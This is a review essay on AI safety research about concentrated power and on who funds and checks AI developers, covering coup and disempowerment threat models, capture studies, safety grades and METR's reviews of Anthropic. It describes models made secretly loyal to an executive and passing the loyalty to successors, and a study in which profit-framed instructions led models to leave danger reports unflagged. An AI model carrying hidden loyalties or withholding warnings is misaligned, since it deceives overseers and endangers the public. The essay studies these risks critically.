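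## Concentrated power as a subject of safety research, 2020 to 2026

Concentrated power was a side issue in AI safety in 2020, when Critch and Krueger warned that institutions that collaborate too closely might gain too much power over everyone else. By 2025 safety researchers were writing whole reports about it. Some of this work is about companies' influence over the rules meant to restrain them. The best-known reports are about future AI systems so capable that a leader, or an entire economy, could do without human help.

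### Corporate power as an obstacle to regulation

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. They wrote mainly for technical researchers, and most of the document concerns how to train, test and interpret models. But one of the 18 problems is weak governance, and there they say corporate power may stop governments from regulating AI well.

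AI companies and their suppliers are rich and lobby more every year, so the rules may come to favour them. The value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for language models, had grown about fivefold in a year to over $2 trillion. Companies can also sway public opinion through the design of their products, for example by deciding how a chatbot answers political questions. Academics might counter this influence, but many depend on company money. Anwar and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that a large majority of AI researchers have received such funding. They cite Abdalla and Abdalla, whose figure for direct funding was only about half.

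They ask policy researchers to document corporate influence and to find out where companies' interests diverge from the public's. They also want studies of whether unusual company structures protect the public, and tools that measure how much models shift people's opinions. They observe that developers are technically best equipped to find faults in their models but may have little reason to disclose them. At least five of their questions, roughly 2 per cent of the total, concern corporate influence or accountability for harm. This share is about as small as in the counts of published papers.

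Their definitions make concentrated power harder to recognize as a safety problem. They call a model aligned when it tries to do what its developer intends, and they acknowledge that a developer could use alignment to make a model more dangerous. Their definition of safety excludes intentional harm. Under these definitions, a company that used a perfectly obedient model to suppress its critics would have neither an alignment problem nor a safety problem.

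In the same year Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, did some of the documenting. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six at American non-profits and foundations, and four at European or British organisations. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI. These came up most often:

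| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
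| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |

Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. By that standard, most of the experts they interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies might use regulation to keep out competitors, and two of them dismissed the idea. This counts against the theory that safety rules are a plot against smaller rivals, although the interviews took place more than two years before the smokescreen dispute of 2026.

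One former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than officials do. A British expert said this can turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a matter for specialists. That is awkward for safety researchers who say their main contribution to accountability is better tests. Regulators need the tests, but a debate only about test results favours whoever has the most data. Wei and colleagues recommend four measures that would limit the influence companies already have: more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and better access to policymakers for civil society groups.

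Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used stronger terms in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling the problem a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles about large international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns of capture and compared AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can establish that companies use a tactic, but it is a poor guide to how often the tactic works because journalists seek out conflict. Both capture studies appeared at AI ethics conferences, so sorting papers by venue would classify them as AI ethics regardless of their authors' concerns.

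### Leaders who no longer need staff

Anwar and colleagues ask whether automation could weaken skilled workers' ability to resist immoral uses of technology. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, builds a detailed theory on that possibility.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse. Their ability to refuse is a check on leaders that exists without any law, and replacing them with AI systems and robots removes it. A general who needs 3,000 soldiers to take the capital must win over or deceive all of them, and any one might warn the government, but he would not have to persuade robots trained to obey him. If AI systems also run the ministries and factories, strikes and civil disobedience will not bring him down afterwards, and he can eventually discard even the allies who helped him.

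The first of three risk factors Forethought identifies is AI systems openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of its scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity, so it obeys any legal order. Nobody in the scenario is planning a coup, but the company now has a workforce that will follow orders its engineers would have refused.

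The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive with such a workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might end up controlling military robots. The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials could have millions of copies working on weapons, hacking and political strategy while everyone else used weaker models. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so this group would not need to defeat a whole army. Exclusive access would also help the group hide secret loyalties, because outsiders would lack the skill to find them.

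Forethought concludes that solving alignment would not remove the danger of concentrated power, since a developer could align a model with one person's wishes. Lazar and Nelson's argument supported a similar conclusion, but Forethought reasons about catastrophe, the safety field's traditional concern.

The paper's recommendations are unusually specific. It recommends that developers train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting secret loyalties. Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, ideally with access to the training data and code. Different teams should control different stages of development, and security should hold even against the company's most senior executives. Companies should tell outsiders, including legislators from all the major parties, what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They should also have strong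 independent boards and protect whistleblowers. Governments should make these measures compulsory, buy military AI from several suppliers, and avoid merging the leading projects into one unless other risks require it. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, used their racing model to argue for merging.

These proposals treat a developer's chief executive as a possible threat, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that safety researchers blame only the model. Their weakness is that they would often depend on the people they restrain to adopt them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that no company can cancel government oversight on its own, and that removing a well-justified safeguard attracts attention. This reply is fairly convincing if the company acts alone, but much less so if the head of state is part of the plot.

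The danger Forethought describes requires systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report appeared, but a milder version may already affect ordinary companies. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested language models in a simplified corporate setting and found that a single sentence naming profit as the main objective made them more permissive about signs of danger, even though nobody had told them to discount risk. Even mild wording such as "sound business judgment" had this effect, though only in borderline cases. An employee who reads a worrying report about a product can insist that someone investigate. If a model reads the reports instead and doesn't flag the doubtful ones, managers may never hear of the problem.

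*The Profit Alignment Problem* classes this as an alignment failure on the grounds that companies would not endorse dismissing safety warnings. That assumption is generous, since some companies have dismissed such warnings for years without using AI. The classification is also a small example of neglect by framing, because it blames the model's misalignment when the company wrote the instruction. However, the study does discuss what its results mean for corporate governance.

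### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and citizens can vote a government out or refuse to cooperate with it. These threats become less effective as AI systems replace human labour and judgement.

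For example, a government funded mainly by income tax loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated, so it has a financial reason to pay for hospitals and schools. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken, and it would have a new reason to keep those companies happy. Kulveit and colleagues think that many small changes of this kind could add up to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile system. They call for more research and data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions.

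In the coup Forethought describes, a few people take power from everyone else, whereas in gradual disempowerment humans in general lose influence, perhaps including the executives and shareholders who profited early on. Critics of corporate power will object that people who speak of "humanity" overlook the period before this, when the owners of AI companies would be gaining at other people's expense. That period could last decades, and it is when regulation would be most useful.

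Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls such slow processes accumulative risk. Smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, years of AI-generated disinformation might leave a country so divided that a cyberattack it could once have survived brings down its government. Most writers on existential risk have instead had in mind what she calls decisive risk, a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

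If Kasirzadeh is right that work on present harms is also work on existential risk, the distraction claim rests partly on a false choice. But her argument, like Loi and colleagues' speculation about collapse, describes a possible route to catastrophe without establishing how likely societies are to follow it rather than recover, as they have from most past disruptions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, observes that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. This is a large assumption, because companies would have to keep raising money, and governments would have to keep allowing them to build, through mass unemployment and political turmoil. It also affects who seems responsible, since nobody has to explain a decision to continue if progress simply continues. This objection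 applies only partly to Kulveit and colleagues, who want people to moderate the growth of AI's influence.

Other accounts of the process mention hardly any decisions. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI's abilities lead to its widespread use, which takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. The proposed remedies mostly apply after the technology has spread, and involve managing its adoption and providing for the people it displaces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise lists power concentration among systemic risks, which it defines as threats that "no single actor intended". That definition may fit a slow decline in workers' bargaining power, but a company that buys its rivals or lobbies against a bill intends to become more powerful.

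### Whom 272 experts held responsible

A large expert survey suggests that worry about concentrated power extends well beyond these few papers. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

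Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming no new measures against AI risk and once assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

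| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Power centralisation means that power and resources become concentrated among those who own or can use powerful AI. Both risks are clearly near the top in average severity, but the differences are too small to make the exact order meaningful. The experts expected practical measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, but to cut the chance of one from power centralisation by only about two fifths.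 One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which helps them stay ahead.

Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation and 68 in competitive dynamics, and specialists may exaggerate the dangers they study. But all the experts also named the three risks that worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

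The experts also rated seven groups on how responsible they were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

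It is less clear what the experts expect developers to do, because participants gave a single score for ability, duty and causal role together. A high score for power centralisation could mean that developers can fix it or merely that they cause it. Saeri and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They say that technical safeguards cannot resolve problems of market structure, which are matters for competition policy and labour protection, and they call for regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency.

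The results would be strong evidence against neglect if the panel represented AI safety researchers, but nobody knows how far it does. Saeri and colleagues recruited people through a database they had compiled, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or by referral, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk.

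Saeri and colleagues did not report how many participants belonged to the safety field, so the nearest substitute is participants' self-reported expertise. Forty-six per cent claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue goals of their own, a standard safety topic, and 37 per cent in discrimination, a standard ethics topic, though many could have claimed both. Of the 227 who gave an employer, nine worked for frontier AI companies and 102 for universities. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the results. The experts' reasons for assigning most of the responsibility to developers are sound enough that the funding is not needed to explain their conclusion, although a bank that uses AI might welcome it.

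### Future coups and present companies

Critics can reply that most of this work concerns a future seizure or loss of power, while AI companies already have plenty of power. A firm can already fund election campaigns against regulation, as some AI investors and executives have done, or set terms that its customers must accept. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like legal activities such as lobbying. Its safeguards would therefore have to allow a great deal of ordinary corporate influence.

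In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose a remedy for market power that companies already have. They argue that a newspaper may spend heavily on an investigation, but anyone can copy the result for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI makes it even easier to extract value from other people's work. The profit goes to companies large enough to exploit information at scale, and those who produce it lose their incentive to continue.

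Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain as groups, and they ask AI safety advocates to campaign for this alongside them. An AI company can train on other archives if one newspaper withholds its own, but it has a reason to negotiate if 500 newspapers withhold theirs together. An organisation acting for the group could demand payment, limits on how the company uses the data, and regular reports. Governments would need to confirm that such alliances do not break competition law.

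They prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone, partly because AI companies have the political influence to resist regulators. But the companies could use the same influence to oppose the legal protection that these alliances need. Bargaining also gives people little control over data that companies have already copied. If models can learn well enough from text written by other models, the threat to withhold new data will weaken too, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes strikes losing their force.

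Set beside this proposal, the other recommendations differ in how far they would limit companies' present power:

| Work | What it recommends | Effect on companies' present power |
|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Research on corporate influence, company structures and accountability | Indirect, through what the research uncovers |
| Wei and colleagues | Independent funding, ethics and transparency rules, public expertise | Would limit political influence |
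| Forethought | Audits, divided control, disclosure, several suppliers | Would limit executives' secrecy and control, but not lobbying |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Research, coordination, comprehensive regulation | Depends on what the regulation contains |
| Saeri and colleagues | Regulation, liability, compulsory insurance, transparency | Would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause |
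| Vincent and colleagues | Collective bargaining over data | Would limit market power |

The critics' reply is right about what *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Gradual Disempowerment* aim to prevent. It is only partly right about Forethought's remedies, several of which would be useful even if no one ever attempted a coup. A company would also be more accountable for ordinary misconduct if the legislature knew how it used its computing power and its employees could safely report what they saw. The reply does not apply to Wei and colleagues, who studied lobbying as it was happening.

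There is a reasonable case for concentrating on the future danger, because voters and courts can eventually undo a bad law or break up a monopoly, whereas a ruler with an obedient AI workforce might never lose power. But Forethought also says that its safeguards must be in place before AI can give real help to a coup. Governments will have to impose many of these safeguards, including the outside audits that California dropped from SB 53, on companies that are lobbying now.

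## Who checks the developers and who pays the checkers

California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not send anyone to check how the frameworks work in practice. Non-profits do much of that checking. Some grade companies from public documents, some collect evidence of broken promises, and since August 2026 one has worked inside a developer's offices. These non-profits need funding, and much of the funding for AI safety comes from people who invested in AI companies or work for them.

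### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies letter grades, as American schools do. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

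Seven outside experts graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 survey of existential safety. Each reviewer graded only areas they knew, from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results.

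| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
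| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | F |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Scores seem to be rounded down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI missed a second C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. With only seven reviewers, one changing their mind could change either company's grade.

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores. Most of the rest concern the company: whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, whether employees can safely report dangers, how it deals with the armed forces, and what it tells legislators about regulation. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had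 weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established a durable alternative.

The Index is evidence against the claim that safety groups study only models. But the institute cannot verify what companies write about themselves, and it admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Two indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised.

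The panel also includes Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute that in her case. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether she graded OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

The institute says its section on current harms does not capture some harms, including concentration of power, because they are difficult to measure and compare. A company that fails the assessment loses only some of its reputation. Mistral, which came last, did not answer the survey.

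### A file on OpenAI

The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's small watchdog group, looks for specific promises that companies have broken. In June 2025 it published "The OpenAI Files" with the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The Files are an online archive of corporate documents, court filings, press reports and statements by former employees.

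The OpenAI Files cover OpenAI's restructuring, the conduct of its leaders, its record on safety and openness, and possible conflicts of interest. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit that controlled the company would get the rest. The archive compares this promise with OpenAI's later plans to remove the cap, as investors had demanded. Other pages collect both former employees' complaints about hurried safety tests and the exit agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticising the company.

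Most of this was already public, and an archive meant to document concerns will contain little that is favorable to OpenAI. The archive is still useful because a legislator or journalist can compare what OpenAI promised in 2019 with what it proposed in 2025 without weeks of searching. The Midas Project said it had received no money or help from Elon Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors.

In February 2026, according to Fortune, the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a published framework gives a three-person organisation specific commitments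 to hold a company to, a benefit that critics of disclosure laws tend to miss. But only California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty.

### Two reviews of Anthropic

Readers can't tell from a company's public documents what it has left out. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, has tried to find out by reading Anthropic's internal material. In the autumn of 2026 it published several reviews, on very different terms.

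In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models as of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes to the review after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

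Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

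That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is no reason to expect more capable models to be safe. Someone who read only the public report would also have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than the reviewers did.

METR's much larger November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop new models faster than anyone can check them.

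Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models themselves.

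METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

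Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

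In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have hastened that statement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

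### What METR could not compel

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not disclose the redacted material, so readers have to trust METR for much of the result.

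Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, added that the details were commercially sensitive and admitted that their absence made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument has some merit, because in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing other teams' capabilities can increase the danger, and instructions for speeding up AI research would be especially dangerous in the hands of a careless rival. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's market position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

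Anthropic could also refuse requests. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was probably the most valuable part of the plan for anyone interested in corporate responsibility, because it would have compared the company's stated priorities with its use of computing power.

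METR was at least free to report the cancellation. Its agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and the disclosure embarrassed Anthropic publicly. This is still only partial accountability, because METR could publish a conclusion but not fine Anthropic, delay a release or demand the rest of the data.

In mid-October, while the study was still under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people involved had company equipment and desks. Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

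Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, whereas METR stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR also has about 35 employees, few of whom directly evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check and that offering it as one looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

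The first part of this argument is right, and more staff would not fix the problem, but the conclusion goes too far. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then published a second, updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An evaluator that can get a company to rewrite its argument has some influence, but it has no authority to compel a company that does not want to listen.

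### From a grant to OpenAI to shares in Anthropic

Funders of this work have long had ties to AI companies. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became the field's largest funder, gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance.

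Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal connections on its page about the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with five others. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and, as Fortune reported in 2025, later joined Anthropic.

The disclosure was candid, and it shows the difficulty. The field was tiny in 2017, so any funder who knew the subject was likely to know the applicants, and one who didn't know them would have had trouble judging their work. That excuse has weakened as the field has grown.

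Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that $124 million round. His policy has been to invest in AI companies and give the proceeds to AI safety. The case for it is that somebody will finance these companies anyway, so an investor who worries about the risks may be heard on concerns that others would not raise, and the profits then pay for research. Tallinn has doubted the results, telling Semafor in April 2023 that he thought he had failed.

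Tallinn is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, whose Index ranks Anthropic first. The outside panel is a sensible protection against that conflict of interest, and a grader who favored Anthropic would not have given it a C+ with complaints about broken promises and military work. Readers of the Index should still know about the conflict.

The sums involved are about to become much larger. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At KQED's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion if the 5 per cent refers to all of Anthropic's shares. The founders' pledge is worth another $12 billion for each 1 per cent of the company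 they own.

Employees can add to this through a matching scheme. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to give three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of the employee's grant. It later reduced the offer to one for one, on up to a quarter. Under the early offer, an employee with a grant worth $10 million could donate $5 million and Anthropic would add $15 million, for a total of $20 million. Under the later offer, the same employee could donate $2.5 million and Anthropic would match it, for a total of $5 million. The scheme has a cost for other shareholders. Weinberg noted in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had reported a large non-cash charitable expense to prospective investors.

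Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because the donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes, and have so far only pledged the money. But even a small share would transform the field. One per cent of $75 billion is $750 million, more than twice the $336 million that Loi and colleagues counted as Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety.

The value of the gifts will also depend on Anthropic's share price. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week and then rose to about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. Unlike in ordinary philanthropy, a non-profit that expects a donation in Anthropic shares loses money if it publishes something that makes investors think less of Anthropic.

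### Influence without instructions

Donors can shape AI safety research without telling anyone what to work on. Suppose 200 employees of an AI company each give $1 million, with no conditions, to the safety group they most admire. People who thought the company should not exist mostly went to work elsewhere, so few of the 200 will fund a campaign to close it or to make it liable for everything its models do. Groups that want a ban therefore can't hire, but groups that design tests can, and after five years the field has many more testers than campaigners. This happens even though every donor gave sincerely and nobody changed an opinion for money.

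Access works in a similar way. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. To its credit, it criticised them anyway. Other evaluators who notice the same risk might soften their wording or avoid asking for awkward data, without outsiders ever learning of it.

Evaluators' career prospects can also create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR handled the conflict properly, but similar ones are likely because few employers want people who can evaluate an advanced model, and the ones that pay best are the companies whose models need evaluating. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years may have a reason to judge its models leniently.

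Friendship may influence evaluators as much as money does. METR has said, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also said that it rents space in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. It is unpleasant to write that a friend's work is inadequate. But an evaluator who knows a developer's staff may also hear about problems that never reach an official report. A rule that kept evaluators away from everyone in the industry would probably make them more independent but less well informed.

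### What studies of industry money have found

Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco rested largely on medicine, where researchers have tested the effect of company funding many times. Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies of drugs and devices were about 1.34 times as likely to favour the product in their conclusions if its industry had sponsored them. At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would.

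The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, which is worrying because it suggests that careful methods don't remove the effect of sponsorship. Even when each study is sound, a company can make the studies misleading as a group by comparing its drug with a weak rival, giving the rival at too low a dose, or paying only for trials it expects to win.

Outside medicine, the differences can be larger. In 2007, Lesser and colleagues reviewed research on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Of the experiments with independent funding, 37 per cent reached conclusions unfavourable to the drink, compared with none of those funded entirely by industry. The sample was small, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the direction agrees with the medical evidence.

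The work most relevant to AI safety is about how sponsors influence which questions get studied. In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas, in fields such as medicine, nutrition and tobacco. They found that companies tend to favour research on products they can sell, and that this can draw attention away from questions that matter more for public health. A scientist can spend a whole career on a sponsor's questions without reporting a false result, so counting errors in published papers would not show whether AI safety research neglects some topics because it depends on developers.

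I am not sure how much of this applies to donations from employees. A drug company chooses a particular trial, often helps design it, and profits directly if the result is good. An Anthropic employee who gives to a safety group usually does none of these things. Employees also disagree with one another and with their managers, and many took the job because AI frightened them. Their gifts could pay for research the company would never have commissioned. For these reasons, I do not expect anything like the soft-drink result.

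A developer's employees hold shares that rise in value with the company, and they have the common outlook of people who chose the same employer. Both are more likely to affect which groups grow than what any one group reports.

### What the funded groups reply

Safety groups can point out that they criticise the companies their donors made money from. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety. METR criticised Anthropic's February and August reports, and in October it and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, described gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. The Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, found that Google DeepMind had presented a capability result as progress on safety, and its sister organisation sponsored SB 1047.

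This is good evidence against the cruder form of the charge, in which money buys silence. It does not rule out a subtler form, in which money favors milder criticism. METR mostly criticizes companies for drawing conclusions their evidence does not support, and a company can respond by producing better evidence. Such criticism burdens a company much less than a demand for strict liability or a halt to training. Some people in the field hold harsher views, as its quarrel with Anthropic over the company's promises shows. Grant records could show whether they get a fair share of the new money.

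METR also says in its defence that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Bot Mutiny's account of the November assessment confirms this, but adds that Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data. Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash and that METR receives millions of dollars' worth. But an evaluator has to use a model to test it, and if it paid full price, its donors' money would go to the company. Free tokens are a problem mainly if METR comes to need them for its other research, since the company could then harm that research by withdrawing them.

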